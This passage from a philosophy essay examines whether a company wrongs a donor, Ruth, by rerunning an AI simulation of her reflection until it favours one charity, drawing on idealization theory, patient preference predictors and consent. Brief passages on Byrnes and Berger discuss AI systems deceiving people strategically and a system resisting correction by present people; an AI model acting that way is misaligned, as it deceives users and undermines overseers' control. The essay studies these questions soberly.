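- If there isn't, the evidence about Ruth supports several charities equally well. By picking A because it is A, the operator makes a choice that Ruth never made and presents it as hers.

In neither case has the company done what she asked, but both claims need some qualification.

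### If there is a fact about what Ruth would want

If Ruth would choose charity B after careful reflection, the operator's answer is wrong, even though it came from a defensible procedure. Similarly, a doctor who repeats a blood test until it comes back normal can end up with a wrong result, even though each test was done properly.

If she would choose A, her money goes to the right place. But the operator would probably have found a run ending in A even for a donor who preferred B, so her money went there by coincidence.

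When a steered simulation gives the right answer, it isn't always by luck. Suppose Ruth's sister runs the system. She has known Ruth for fifty years, is sure that Ruth would choose B, and reruns the simulation until it outputs B. If she knows Ruth as well as she thinks, it isn't luck that the answer is right. But then the evidence for B is her knowledge of Ruth, and the simulation adds nothing to it. She should say that she knows what Ruth would want, rather than present B as the result of a simulation. The company can't defend its steering this way, because its reasons for favouring A have nothing to do with Ruth.

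It is also possible that every defensible setting leads to A. The operator was ready to try different settings until one led to A, but the first one did, and any other defensible setting would have too. "Ruth would want A" then seems to be true, and an honest operator would have reached the same answer. We can still object to the operator's willingness to steer the result, but that willingness gives us no reason to reject the answer.

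To prove this, the company would have to follow Cummins's advice to researchers and publish the results from every defensible setting, including any that ended in B.

Many real cases probably fall in between. If 90 of 100 defensible settings lead to A, it is accurate to report that Ruth would probably want A. An operator that steers towards A and reports it as certain exaggerates a little, while one that steers towards B badly misrepresents what she would want.

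### If there is no such fact

Suppose instead that half the defensible settings lead to A and half to B, and that nothing about Ruth favours either half. "Ruth would want A" is then not plainly false, but it isn't true either on one common philosophical treatment of vagueness, under which a statement is true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. By that standard, it is true that Ruth would want either A or B, but the company claims more than the facts support when it says she would want A.

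In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2024) says that he trusts navigation apps so blindly that they could easily get him to drive past particular billboards or restaurants. If two routes take equally long and the app picks the one with the billboard, he could object that an advertiser chose it, even though the route is no worse.

An honest procedure might have ended in A, but that doesn't make it fair for the company to select a run because it ended in A. The company might reply that somebody has to break a tie, but the organizer of a lottery can't justify giving the prize to a friend by saying that the friend's ticket might have won. John Rawls made a similar point about gambling, where fair bets make the outcome fair only if people actually carry them out.

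Riker's defence of the club chairperson also applies to the operator, who can't overrule a preference that Ruth doesn't have. But the decision was still hers to make. Suppose a will leaves a house to "my nephew", and the dead man had two. Either nephew would fit the words, but the ambiguity doesn't entitle the executor to choose the one he likes better.

### Why reflection may not lead to one answer

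People's values would be easier to extrapolate if they were written down in their heads. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a robot called Clippy, whose program has a slot containing the instruction to maximize paperclips. Engineers could make Clippy far more knowledgeable and check that the slot still contained the same instruction. People have no such slot, only feelings, habits and principles that partly conflict, which an idealization is supposed to turn into consistent values. The operator therefore has nothing to compare the result with, and cannot check whether the procedure has clarified Ruth's values or replaced them.

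This makes it hard to tell insight from corruption. In another of Carlsmith's examples, someone who considers herself an altruist learns that a certain novel would turn her into an egoist. The novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors. She might call it brainwashing before reading it, but she would call it a revelation afterwards. The operator has to decide whether the simulated Ruth reads the novel. If she does, she may not want to give anything to charity.

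Giving the simulated Ruth *all* the information would remove the need to choose which books she reads, but she might still reach different conclusions if she read them in a different order. Information also may not resolve every conflict among her values. Even if she knows exactly how likely B's research is to succeed and how many people it would help, she still has to decide how much a small chance of an enormous benefit matters to her.

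Sobel and Rosati doubted in the 1990s that any single viewpoint could take in everything an ideal adviser needs to know. Sobel argued in 1994 that descriptions of different lives aren't enough, because some experiences have to be lived to be understood. But if the adviser lives one life after another, the earlier ones will affect how she experiences the later ones. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she will have to remember them all at the end to compare them, and it is unclear whether anyone could do this without distortion. Rosati argued that what people can appreciate depends on their character, and that the traits that let someone appreciate one kind of life may keep her from appreciating another. An adviser who could appreciate every life might be so unlike Ruth that it would be hard to say why the adviser's preferences should count as Ruth's.

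A computer can carry out part of Sobel's forgetting procedure by resetting the model after each argument. This stops one argument from affecting how the model responds to the next, but the operator still has to design the final comparison. The problem is also smaller for Ruth, who is choosing a charity rather than a whole life, but she may still have to compare, say, relief from chronic pain with the recovery of someone's sight without having experienced either.

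Asking Ruth which procedure is right may not settle the question. The actual Ruth may be as undecided about procedures as she is about charities, and she can make mistakes about both. To ask an idealized Ruth instead, the operator would first need a procedure for idealizing her. Carlsmith compares this *circularity* to telling a group that can't agree on a voting method to choose one by using the best voting method.

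The idealized Ruth's approval would also prove very little. If the operator starts with A's documented results and the simulated Ruth comes to believe that documented results matter most, she will probably approve of having started with them. A simulated Ruth who ended up preferring B could approve of the opposite order just as sincerely. Carlsmith points out that if he could brainwash someone into maximizing paperclips, he could probably also make them see the brainwashing as "seeing the light."

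Longer reflection doesn't remove the difficulty. If ten copies of Ruth think for a thousand years and check one another's reasoning, we can still ask why the operator didn't use a hundred copies or let them think longer.

Carlsmith also worries about *passivity*. Suppose Ruth's only rule is to give wherever she would give if she were fully informed. Once she is fully informed, the rule amounts to giving wherever she would give, which doesn't help her decide. At some point she has to choose rather than try to predict her choice.

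Carlsmith concludes that we should treat idealized versions of ourselves as advisers whom we can follow or ignore. When a friend worried that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books, Carlsmith thought the friend was free to reject that self's values. If this is right, Ruth could reject A even if every defensible setting led to it. She may already have chosen to follow her idealized self by telling the system to follow her considered view. But she chose to follow the result of careful reflection, and if there are several such results, she hasn't chosen among them.

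Some questions about Ruth can still be answered despite these problems. Carlsmith accepts that different procedures may converge, and that even if they don't, they may agree on a good deal. Hardly any plausible version of Carlsmith would want to spend its resources on eating as many bricks as possible. Similarly, any defensible procedure would probably reject a charity that spends its donations on parties for its directors. Procedures are more likely to disagree about good charities with different strengths. This is where the company has the most room to steer, and it can do so without lying about any charity.

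### Why an idealized preference should count

In *Why idealize?*, the philosopher David Enoch (2005) uses a comparison with a watch to criticize theories on which idealized desires *make* things good for someone. It makes sense to change the battery in a watch that might be wrong, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If whatever it showed were automatically the right time, you would have no reason to improve it.

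Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, summarizes the argument against idealizing desires and replies to it. If desires are what make things good for people, their actual desires should obviously count. But people often want things that turn out badly for them, such as marriage to a high-school sweetheart with whom they are incompatible, and idealized desires give more plausible answers. The natural reason to idealize, though, is that it makes desires a more reliable guide to something independent of them, as a new battery makes a watch a better guide to the time. Theories that ground value in desire deny that there is any such thing.

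Enoch considers other reasons for idealizing. One is that idealized desires give the right answers, but he says this isn't enough, because in principle many different theories could do that. Another comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who noted that people who are unsure whether something is good for them ordinarily try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replies that they do so because they think they are finding out about a value that is already there. He accepts that the theory is easier to defend if its supporters admit they are revising how people ordinarily think about value.

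The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) gives one reason not to rely on actual attitudes. If disapproving of something were enough to make it wrong for you, you could never be mistaken, and you would have nothing to gain from reflection. Ruth evidently thinks her present preferences could be improved, since she asked for careful reflection. This is a good reason to allow that what she would want on reflection may differ from what she wants now, but it doesn't settle which procedure should determine what she would want.

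Sobel has a more specific answer. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, although she would love it if she tried it. Informing her is meant to ensure that her preference is about what pineapple is really like, and this doesn't require any independent fact about the value of pineapple. Sobel also doubts that philosophers adopted idealization to get the answers they already wanted, because it is hard to predict what a fully informed person would want. Ruth's operator doesn't have this difficulty, because it sees the result of every run.

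Enoch disputes Sobel's defence in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but Ruth's case doesn't depend on who is right. If idealization is a way to discover something independent, such as which charity does the most good, steering is like tampering with a measuring instrument. If Sobel is right, an idealized preference has authority because it comes from an accurate understanding of the options, and choosing an order of arguments because it leads to A doesn't improve that understanding. The company would need a different view, that any answer from a defensible procedure has authority just because the procedure produced it, and neither philosopher's argument supports that.

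### What a fair simulated deliberation would require

Sobel compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tasters clean their palates between flavours, are equally hungry for each one, and try the flavours in different orders. The test is also *double-blind*, so nobody, including its designer, can look for the result they want. These rules can be written without knowing which flavour should win. Ideally, the rules for a fair simulation of Ruth's reflection could also be written without knowing what she should conclude, since otherwise whoever writes them could build in the answer.

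The operator could run the simulation with the arguments in many different orders and accept the result only if it stays the same. Stating this condition doesn't require knowing which charity is right, and checking it takes fairly few runs. If one order in ten led to B, 29 orders picked at random would all lead to A less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ is about 0.047). Some orders make no sense, such as one that puts a reply before the objection it answers, so somebody has to decide which orders count.

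A stable answer can still be wrong. A model would pass the test if it ignored every argument and always picked the most famous charity, or if the same misleading argument always determined its answer, wherever that argument came in the order. Failing the test doesn't necessarily mean the simulation is defective, because people's values depend partly on whom they meet and what they read first. An accurate model of Ruth might therefore give different answers, and the operator should then report that her reflection has no single outcome.

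**No reliance on known biases.** Some biases can be identified without taking a view on charities, such as a model changing its answer when only the wording changes. But suppose Ruth cares more about a sick child she has seen in a photograph than about a thousand she has only read about. This could be a bias, or it could be how she values personal connection. Carlsmith asks what would count as a bias in someone's values if no independent truth about value exists, and why we should trust a person's calm judgments over their heated ones.

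The operator could correct only the tendencies Ruth would rather not have. This would respect her view of herself, but it would put her wishes about her feelings above the feelings themselves. Carlsmith points out that both are her attitudes, and that it isn't obvious why one should take priority over the other.

Giving each charity equal time to argue its case makes a charity with a weak case look stronger than it is. Giving each one time in proportion to the strength of its case would be better, but somebody would first have to judge that strength, which is much of what the simulation is supposed to find out. A court avoids this problem by letting each side choose its own arguments within the same limits. The operator could do the same by giving each charity an advocate, and nobody would need to know beforehand which charity should win. The result would still depend on how skilful the advocates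 were and which charities were included.

Carlsmith also discusses testing whether a method of persuasion would have worked regardless of its content. If a gifted speaker could convince the simulated Ruth to support any charity at all, we learn little about her from his success in convincing her to support A. The operator could check this by having the same speaker argue for each charity in turn. But the test can't be strict, because many attachments people value would fail it. Someone who loves her home town would probably have loved another if she had grown up there. The test would also miss the novel that makes people egoists, if the novel succeeds because of its ideas.

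The operator could be kept from seeing the result by committing to its settings before any run and having someone else read the output. This requires no assumptions about the right answer, but, like limiting the operator to one run, it protects Ruth less if the operator can predict what result the settings will produce.

Useful versions of all five conditions can be stated without naming the right charity. None is completely neutral, because they still involve judgments about which orders make sense, which tendencies are biases and who gets an advocate. They therefore rule out some procedures without identifying a single best one. A and B may still be tied after the operator has satisfied all five conditions, and the operator would then have to report the tie.

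### Defining manipulation by what someone would conclude

If we knew what people would conclude on reflection, we could use those conclusions to define manipulation. An AI system would be manipulating people if it pushed them away from those conclusions and giving them good advice if it pushed them closer. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) considers a definition like this, based on what people would figure out for themselves with unlimited time in good circumstances. He wants a concept of manipulation precise enough to build into the motives of a future AI system.

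Byrnes finds the idea worth considering but has several doubts. The result of such reflection may not be well defined, and a person with infinite time to think might go mad. He asks how many people would end up with true beliefs, and whether we would be happy with their conclusions. A system that aimed at people's eventual conclusions might also resist correction from people as they are now. He also has no idea how to train a system to have such an abstract motive.

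His broader worry is that the everyday idea of manipulation rests on a mistaken picture of free will. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, people attribute the act to Bob's will instead of yours, as though a person's will had no causes. The better a system can predict how you will respond to everything it might say, the harder this picture is to apply. Some readers disagreed, and one argued that the idea of deception doesn't depend on this picture, because one agent can get what it wants by causing another to have false beliefs, whether or not anyone's will has causes.

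Defining manipulation as pushing someone away from her idealization is also circular when we apply it to simulated deliberation. An idealization has authority only if the deliberation that produced it was fair, and a fair deliberation presumably can't include manipulation. But under this definition, we need to know her idealization before we can tell whether the deliberation was fair. If we use the idealization that the deliberation itself produced, any procedure could pass the test.

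If a steered idealization still counted as what the person would want, whoever controlled it would also control what counts as manipulation. Suppose the company steers its simulation of Ruth to the result that she would want A. If we accept that result, the slanted arguments in the persuaded version would count as good advice because they move her towards A, and a friend who tells her about the people B's research could help would count as manipulating her.

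### Conditions that real people can be in

Tarsney avoids some of these problems by requiring less than ideal reflection. He says people are in *semi-ideal conditions* for a choice if they have been presented with all the available relevant information and have had enough time to think, given how difficult the choice is. "Available" means available to humanity, for example on the public internet. He doesn't assume that people reason well or draw the right conclusions.

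He then defines two ways an AI system's statement can mislead someone. It is deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions, and manipulative if it tends to do the same to her choices. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 40% chance that B will help more people than A, but would put it at 60% with full information and time. A message that lowers her estimate to 30% is deceptive. So is one that raises it to 90%, because her estimate is then 30 points away from 60% instead of 20.

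Tarsney chose these conditions partly to prevent paternalism. If the standard were what people *ought* to believe or do, a system might hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that people would reach the justified belief that it is safe, or exaggerate the psychological benefits of giving to charity. He doesn't want AI developers to decide what is rational or good for everyone else. We can also put people in approximately semi-ideal conditions and see what they conclude, but we can't observe a perfectly rational Ruth.

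This partly removes the circularity, because the company no longer supplies the standard. Ruth could spend a few weekends reading everything she can find about both charities, and the company couldn't discard the result. But she would have to read it in some order, and she couldn't forget it and start again in a different one. If her conclusion depends on the order, the definition is indeterminate in the same way as the idealization. This matters less when researchers test a system on thousands of people, because they can vary the order between people and measure the average effect.

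Tarsney estimates that running such tests on a single model would take at least thousands of hours of human work, so he suggests training other AI systems to detect misleading statements and add the missing context. But whoever trains those systems gains some control over what counts as misleading. He would want very strong assurances of political neutrality before the law required these systems, for instance that the human feedback used in training came from a random sample of the population.

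The definition depends only on a statement's effects, so a system can manipulate people even if it has no beliefs or intentions. Slanted arguments also don't count as manipulative if they happen to lead to the choice the person would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. If Ruth would endorse giving to A in those conditions, the persuaded version isn't manipulative, even though the system would have used the same arguments on a donor who would endorse B. The steered version falls outside the definition because the system makes no statement to Ruth.

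Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that definitions based on behaviour include simple and less dangerous forms of deception. Berger proposes that a system *strategically* deceives people if it causes them to believe something false, represents it as false, and does so because it has something like a desire for them to believe it. This would separate a system that schemes from one that misleads by accident. But applying the definition requires establishing that the belief is false, which Tarsney wanted to avoid. If there is no fact about which charity Ruth would want, "Ruth would want A" isn't clearly false. The company would be saying something false, however, if it said that an impartial simulation had chosen A.

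### What Ruth would want if the AI had done nothing

Another baseline, which doesn't involve reflection, is what people would have valued if the AI system had done nothing. Byrnes reports that the AI researcher Max Harms suggested it in 2024 while trying to define *corrigibility*, roughly a system's willingness to let people correct it. Harms wanted to stop the system from changing people's values to suit itself, so his measure penalizes it for any difference between this baseline and what people value after it acts.

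This baseline leaves the company much less to design. Nobody has to decide which books an ideal Ruth would read, and if the comparison covers only a short period, the baseline is close to what Ruth already wants. But it treats good advice and manipulation alike. Harms admits that his measure would discourage a system from discussing the history of philosophy with someone, even if she would be glad her views had changed. Byrnes thinks the problem is bigger than that, because plain facts can also change what people want, though he later said he might have overstated his objection. If the system told Ruth that charity B had closed, she would stop wanting to give to it, and the measure might penalize the system for that.

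The measure can also discourage a system from protecting people. Suppose a dishonest fundraiser is about to win Ruth over. If the system did nothing, she would come to share his view, so a warning that stopped this would move her away from the baseline. Harms acknowledges this flaw and suggests making the comparison over a very short time, as if the system had frozen for a minute. Ruth would then have much the same values whether or not the system was helping her keep the fundraiser away. The shorter comparison doesn't solve the problem with good advice, because advice can change someone's mind in less than a minute.

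This measure can't distinguish the steered version from the honest one, because steering redirects Ruth's money without changing her values.

Byrnes also discusses an approach that needs no baseline, in which the system gives people relevant information without aiming at any particular conclusion. He thinks this fits most people's intuitions about manipulation well. But he objects that a system can't explain something new and difficult unless it aims for people to understand it, and what people understand affects what they want. This is a serious problem for a system that teaches, but a less serious one for a system that only simulates Ruth's reflection and has nothing to explain to her. Such a system can aim for an accurate model of Ruth without aiming for A or B.

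## What wrong is done to the person whose modelled will is steered

Even if rerunning Ruth's simulation until it ends in charity A doesn't manipulate her, the company may still wrong her through what it does with her authority, her name and her money. Four separate acts could wrong her. The company *models* Ruth when it builds something from her data that answers in her place. It *steers* the model when it keeps a run because it ended in A. It *reports* the result when it tells anyone that Ruth would want A, and it *acts* on the result when it sends the £10,000.

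Ruth's permission may cover some of these acts and not others. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people give separate permissions for collecting their data, modelling how they think, simulating their reactions and acting for them. Ruth presumably agreed to all four when she signed up, but she didn't agree to the steering.

To see which wrongs depend on which acts, we can vary the steered version in three ways:

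- **Unused.** The company steers the simulation and means to pay A, but Ruth closes her account before it reports or pays anything.
- **Matching.** The company steers the simulation to A and pays, but an honest procedure would have ended in A too.
- **Unauthorised.** Ruth has put £10,000 into a charity account at her bank and hasn't picked a charity. Without asking her, the bank models her from her spending, steers the model to A and sends the money there in her name.

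### Predicting what patients would want

Hospitals already face a problem like the one Ruth gave the company. When patients can't decide for themselves, doctors in many countries ask a *surrogate*, usually a relative, to choose as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard, called *substituted judgement*, into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the surrogate should follow the answer. Ruth's instruction to the system supplies the moral claim in her case, so only the factual question remains.

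Surrogates often get that question wrong. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 studies that put 151 hypothetical scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma for months, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive him if his heart stops. Surrogates predicted the patients' answers correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than the legal next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't help. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that accuracy in the same review was 79% for scenarios about the patient's current health but only 58% for scenarios about dementia.

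Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time, about as often as the surrogates (78.4%). These scenarios were probably easier than the rest, and many gave no percentages, so the researchers had to decide how the rule should treat words like "unlikely".

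Wendler and Annette Rid later proposed a *patient preference predictor*, a program that would predict a patient's choice from facts such as age and gender. Critics, including the philosophers Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin, objected that predicting from other people's preferences fails to respect a patient's own reasons, even if the prediction is accurate. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) by proposing a language model further trained on the patient's own emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires. They also think the critics hold machines to a higher standard than relatives. If a daughter correctly reports what her father recently told her he wanted, people don't usually complain that she failed to appreciate his reasons.

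The personalized predictor is still mostly a proposal. The best evidence in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) is a prototype built by a team that included two of the proposal's critics. Its accuracy was up to 70.6%, roughly what relatives achieve, though the tests were different.

A hospital could steer such a predictor. Earp and colleagues note that designers can give one source of data more influence by training the model on it more times. They want designers to judge these adjustments by their effect on accuracy, but a hospital that wanted to save money could judge them by which treatment they led to. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed supported the idea of predictors, but one common fear was that someone would use them to deny patients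 expensive care.

### Speaking in Ruth's name

*False attribution* means presenting something as a person's decision or considered view when it isn't. If charity A receives £10,000 in Ruth's name, it will probably conclude that she supports its work. It may list her among its supporters, and her friends may give because they think she did.

The philosopher Wendy Salkin has studied *informal representation*, in which people speak for a group without being elected or appointed. On her account, they get this role because an audience treats them as speaking for the group, whose members may not have agreed to it or even know about it. Salkin writes about politics, but audiences can give a company the same kind of power over one person. The more readily they accept its word about what Ruth would want, the more the company's honesty matters. Earp and colleagues discuss a similar worry about hospitals,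 where relatives facing a painful choice may find it hard to resist an answer that seems to come from the patient.

Even when the operator is honest, it would be false to say that Ruth has *decided* on A. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a predictor's output as a reconstruction of someone's likely preferences, which differs in kind from preferences the person has formed, thought about and authorized others to use. An honest operator can respect this difference by saying, "Our simulation suggests that Ruth would choose A." If the steering operator says the same thing, people will wrongly assume that the simulation could have led it to report B.

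This complaint is hardest to defend when the company's answer is true. Suppose a publisher prints "A masterpiece" on the cover of a novel under the name of a critic who never said it, though she has read the novel and privately agrees. The publisher is right about her opinion, but she can still object that it invented her endorsement. Ruth has a similar complaint in the matching variant. She would want A, but the company didn't find this out by the method it claims to have used.

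False attribution requires an audience, and in the unused variant nobody has heard anything about Ruth's wishes. An anonymous payment wouldn't attribute anything to her either, if it left no record of whose wishes it was based on. The complaint is strongest in the unauthorised variant, because the bank had no permission to speak for her.

### Breaking the terms of the task

The company also commits a *breach of trust*, which means using power someone gave you for a purpose other than the one they gave it for. Ruth let the company choose the order of the arguments so that it could find out what she would want, but it chose the order to benefit a charity it liked.

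Ruth gave the company freedom to choose a procedure so that it could do her task well. Using that freedom to favour certain charities is a breach, even if the terms of service allow "any reasonable procedure" and every setting the company tried was reasonable. Similarly, if a client lets an investment manager pick any suitable fund, the manager shouldn't pick the one that pays the manager the highest commission. The company could avoid the breach by announcing that it favours certain charities, but it would then be offering Ruth a different service.

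In the variant where the result goes unused, the company still betrays Ruth's trust, though less seriously than if it had made the payment. A judge who takes a bribe and writes the promised verdict has likewise betrayed his office, even if the parties settle before he can deliver it. If the company's engineers had rerun the simulation only to study the effects of order, and never meant to use the result, they might have misused her data, but they wouldn't have betrayed the trust she placed in the company.

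In the unauthorised variant, the bank has broken a simpler duty to leave Ruth's money alone until she gives an instruction. It hasn't betrayed the task of working out what she would want, because she never gave it that task.

The company has a better defence in the matching variant. Ruth's money went where an honest procedure would have sent it, so she has lost nothing, and the company may say that it can't have wronged her because it didn't harm her.

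This principle would excuse too much. Ruth gives away £10,000 whichever charity receives it, so if she could be wronged only by being harmed, the company could send her money to a charity she wouldn't have wanted without wronging her.

A wider idea of harm could save the principle. Ruth wanted an honest procedure, and perhaps not getting one harms her even if she never finds out. But then the company has also harmed her in the matching variant, and its defence fails.

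The narrower idea of harm faces a well-known counterexample from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein. A stranger lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed and leaves everything as he found it. You are no worse off, but he has wronged you by using your house without your permission. Similarly, under trust law in England and the United States, if a trustee buys trust property for himself, the beneficiaries can generally have the sale undone even if he paid a fair price. One reason for the rule is that beneficiaries can rarely tell whether a trustee with something to gain has judged honestly, just as Ruth can't tell whether the company has.

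A wrong that causes no harm may be minor. In the matching variant, the company owes Ruth an explanation and perhaps a refund of its fee, but it would be hard to argue that it owes her £10,000.

### Leaving Ruth out

*Exclusion* means making a decision without someone who had a right to take part in it. Bonagiri and colleagues illustrate it with Diego, an imaginary patient whose clinic is treating him for depression and anxiety. The clinic builds a model of him from therapy transcripts, prescriptions, sleep data, calls to crisis lines and phone use. Before his therapist changes his treatment, the care team uses the model to test whether a direct message about avoidance would motivate him or make him more ashamed, and whether involving his family would help him keep taking his medication or make him feel betrayed.

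Bonagiri and colleagues call this *simulation without participation*. They worry about "representational authority", when decision-makers let a model's answer stand in for the person's own. They don't object to simulation as such, which could spare Diego some painful trial and error. If Diego says that involving his family would hurt him and the model predicts that it would help, the clinic has to decide whether to believe him or the model. If it never asks him, it may not notice the disagreement.

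Unlike Diego, Ruth asked to be left out, so the honest version doesn't exclude her. But the steered version involves a decision she never delegated. She wanted to know where careful reflection would lead her, and if some runs end in A and others in B, the simulation hasn't settled that. Someone then has to decide what to do next. The company could have messaged Ruth to ask, but it made the decision itself.

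A doctor can't send that message to an unconscious patient, so the debate about predictors is different. Annoni (2024) argues in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* that respecting people's autonomy involves more than giving them the "right" treatment. He doubts that predicting the choices of patients who can no longer decide can respect their autonomy. He would rather justify predictors on the grounds that using them honours a patient's identity and eases the burden on relatives.

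Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, agree with Annoni that autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences, but they think his view of it is too narrow. Annoni argues that if fitting someone's values were enough to respect her autonomy, a doctor could respect a competent patient's autonomy while secretly giving her a placebo, as long as she would probably have preferred it. Earp and colleagues reply that respect requires different things in different circumstances. When people can decide for themselves, their current choices come first, and deceiving them undermines those choices however well the result fits their values. When they can't, they say, following the values they used to hold is the best way left to respect them.

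This is a good reply, and it counts against Ruth's company. Ruth can still decide, so the company can't excuse its secrecy by showing that A fits her values.

How much this matters in the matching variant depends partly on what autonomy is. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, which reports a survey of German physicians, distinguishes autonomy as *sovereignty*, which is forming and expressing your own decision, from autonomy as *authenticity*, which is having decisions fit your preferences. An accurate prediction can help with authenticity but not with sovereignty. If only authenticity mattered, Ruth would have little to complain about when the steered result matches the honest one.

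But Ruth may also have preferences about the method. Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, objects to predictors because people can have strong preferences about how others predict their preferences. Earp and colleagues respond that patients could refuse a predictor in advance or rule out some kinds of data, such as their social media posts. Ruth stated such a preference when she asked for careful reflection, so even on the authenticity view, the company has done only part of what she wanted.

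Ruth's complaint that she was excluded is weakest if she told the company to break any ties itself and not to bother her with questions. The company could then decide without her, but it would still have no reason to think she wanted it to favour A. She was also not excluded if every defensible setting leads to A, because the company had nothing further to ask her. In the unused variant, the company meant to exclude her but never completed the decision. In the unauthorised variant, the bank took the whole decision away from her.

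### Power over what counts as her will

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines *domination* as being subject to someone who can interfere in your choices without having to take your interests and opinions into account. On his view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time.

Ruth's company has this sort of power over her gift. It can pick any charity that some defensible setting leads to, and she can't find out that it did. But an honest operator that could secretly rerun the simulation has the same power. Ruth would be subject to this power even if nobody used it to steer her.

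The complaint is therefore hardest to make against an honest operator, since it seems strange to say that a company wronged Ruth by doing exactly what she asked. More plausibly, the company owes her safeguards, such as a record of every run that an outside auditor can inspect, and wrongs her if it could easily provide them and doesn't.

Doctors and lawyers also have power over their clients, but their mistakes often come to light. A mistake about what someone would have wanted is much harder to catch. Earp and colleagues accept that without a clear record, nobody can know for sure what an incapacitated patient would have chosen. They also say that a predictor should aim at the patient's deeper values rather than the choice the patient would actually have made. For example, doctors shouldn't withhold intravenous drugs just because a patient's morbid fear of needles would have made him refuse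 them.

That aim is sensible, but it turns prediction into something closer to idealization and makes the predictor harder to check. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors against what competent people say they would choose in hypothetical scenarios. On that test, a predictor that ignored a patient's fear of needles could score worse for doing what Earp and colleagues want. The more a system corrects people's choices, the less we can use those choices to check whether it is right.

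A person's objections may not help either. In the example of Diego's clinic, Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that his therapist may come to see his disagreement as a symptom the model predicted, when it should be a reason to revise the model. Similarly, if Ruth complained that she would never have chosen A, her company could reply that she hadn't reflected enough and produce a simulation to prove it.

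The company may object that someone has to choose the settings, and whoever does will have some power over the result. If having that power wronged Ruth, nobody could do what she asked without wronging her.

Somebody must choose, as the company says, but that person doesn't have to see the results before choosing, have a favourite charity or keep the discarded runs secret.

Ruth could also make some of the choices herself. Earp and colleagues would let patients say in advance which information a predictor may use and how much weight it should have compared with their relatives. Bonagiri and colleagues think people should be able to challenge a model's output by saying "this does not represent me", without having to give technical proof that the model is wrong. For Ruth, this would mean telling her the result before the payment and giving her time to stop it. These measures would limit how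 the company could use its influence, but wouldn't remove that influence.

The power exists in all three variants, but it is greatest in the unauthorised one, since Ruth can't cancel a service she doesn't know about. In the unused variant, she can escape it by closing her account, provided the company then deletes her model.

### Using her authority as a tool

People often use each other without doing anything wrong. Ruth uses the company to distribute her money, and the company uses her to earn a fee. Kant objected to treating people *merely* as means. On one common reading, we treat someone this way when our plan works only because that person has no chance to agree to it or refuse.

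The company's plan fits this description. The company needs Ruth's authority, because otherwise it would have no right to send her money to A. It also needs her not to know how it uses that authority, because if she knew, she would probably withdraw it. Her wishes figure in the plan only as a possible obstacle.

The objection is harder to make if the company means well. Suppose it has good evidence that A does more good than B, and Ruth cares about doing good more than anything else. The company could say it shares her aim and is only helping her achieve it. But it could have shown Ruth the evidence, or included it in the simulation and accepted the result. By making sure the simulation chose A, it replaced her judgment with its own. If she had told it to give wherever it thought the money would do the most good, it could have picked A openly, without any simulation.

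This complaint applies fully in the matching variant, because the company would have used Ruth's authority in the same way if she had preferred B. In the unused variant, the company tried to use her authority and failed. In the unauthorised variant, she gave the bank no authority to choose a charity, so the bank invented it, which is closer to forging her signature than to misusing it.

### Modelling without permission

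The bank's model of Ruth is what Bonagiri and colleagues call a *shadow twin*, a model of a person's mind that others build without that person's knowledge or meaningful consent. Building one may not be wrong in itself. A friend who tries to work out what Ruth would like for her birthday is also modelling her without permission, and nobody would object.

Bonagiri and colleagues think a shadow twin is different because it gives other people something they can act on and the person can't control. A model that helps Diego's therapist avoid shaming him could also help a company find the message most likely to exploit him, or help an insurer estimate whether he will stick to his treatment. A model can change how people treat the person it represents even if nobody ever uses it to choose a treatment or a charity. If it predicts that Diego will drop out of therapy, his clinicians may become more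 guarded with him, he may trust them less, and the prediction may come true.

Permission may not fully solve the problem. Pistilli and Trevelin argue in *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) that people can agree to the use of their data but can't meaningfully agree to everything a generative system might produce from it. For example, an actor who records her voice for audiobooks can't foresee that the same system might imitate her endorsing a politician. They add that removing someone's data from a trained model is very hard, so she may be unable to withdraw her consent effectively.

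People regularly authorize decisions they can't foresee, for instance when they appoint a trustee, and they can do so because they limit what the decisions are for. Ruth can therefore consent to the honest version without knowing which charity the simulation will choose. The argument that consent requires foresight has more force when a company goes beyond those limits, as it would if it used Ruth's model to find out which fundraising letters she couldn't resist.

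Hospitals will sometimes have to decide whether to model a patient without the patient's permission. Earp and colleagues list four options for a patient who never agreed to a predictor: ask a surrogate for permission, use only public information, use the predictor anyway, or don't use one. They don't choose between these options, and there is a case for each when the patient is unconscious. Ruth's bank doesn't have that excuse, because it could have phoned her.

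### Which wrongs survive

The table shows which of the five complaints apply in each variant.

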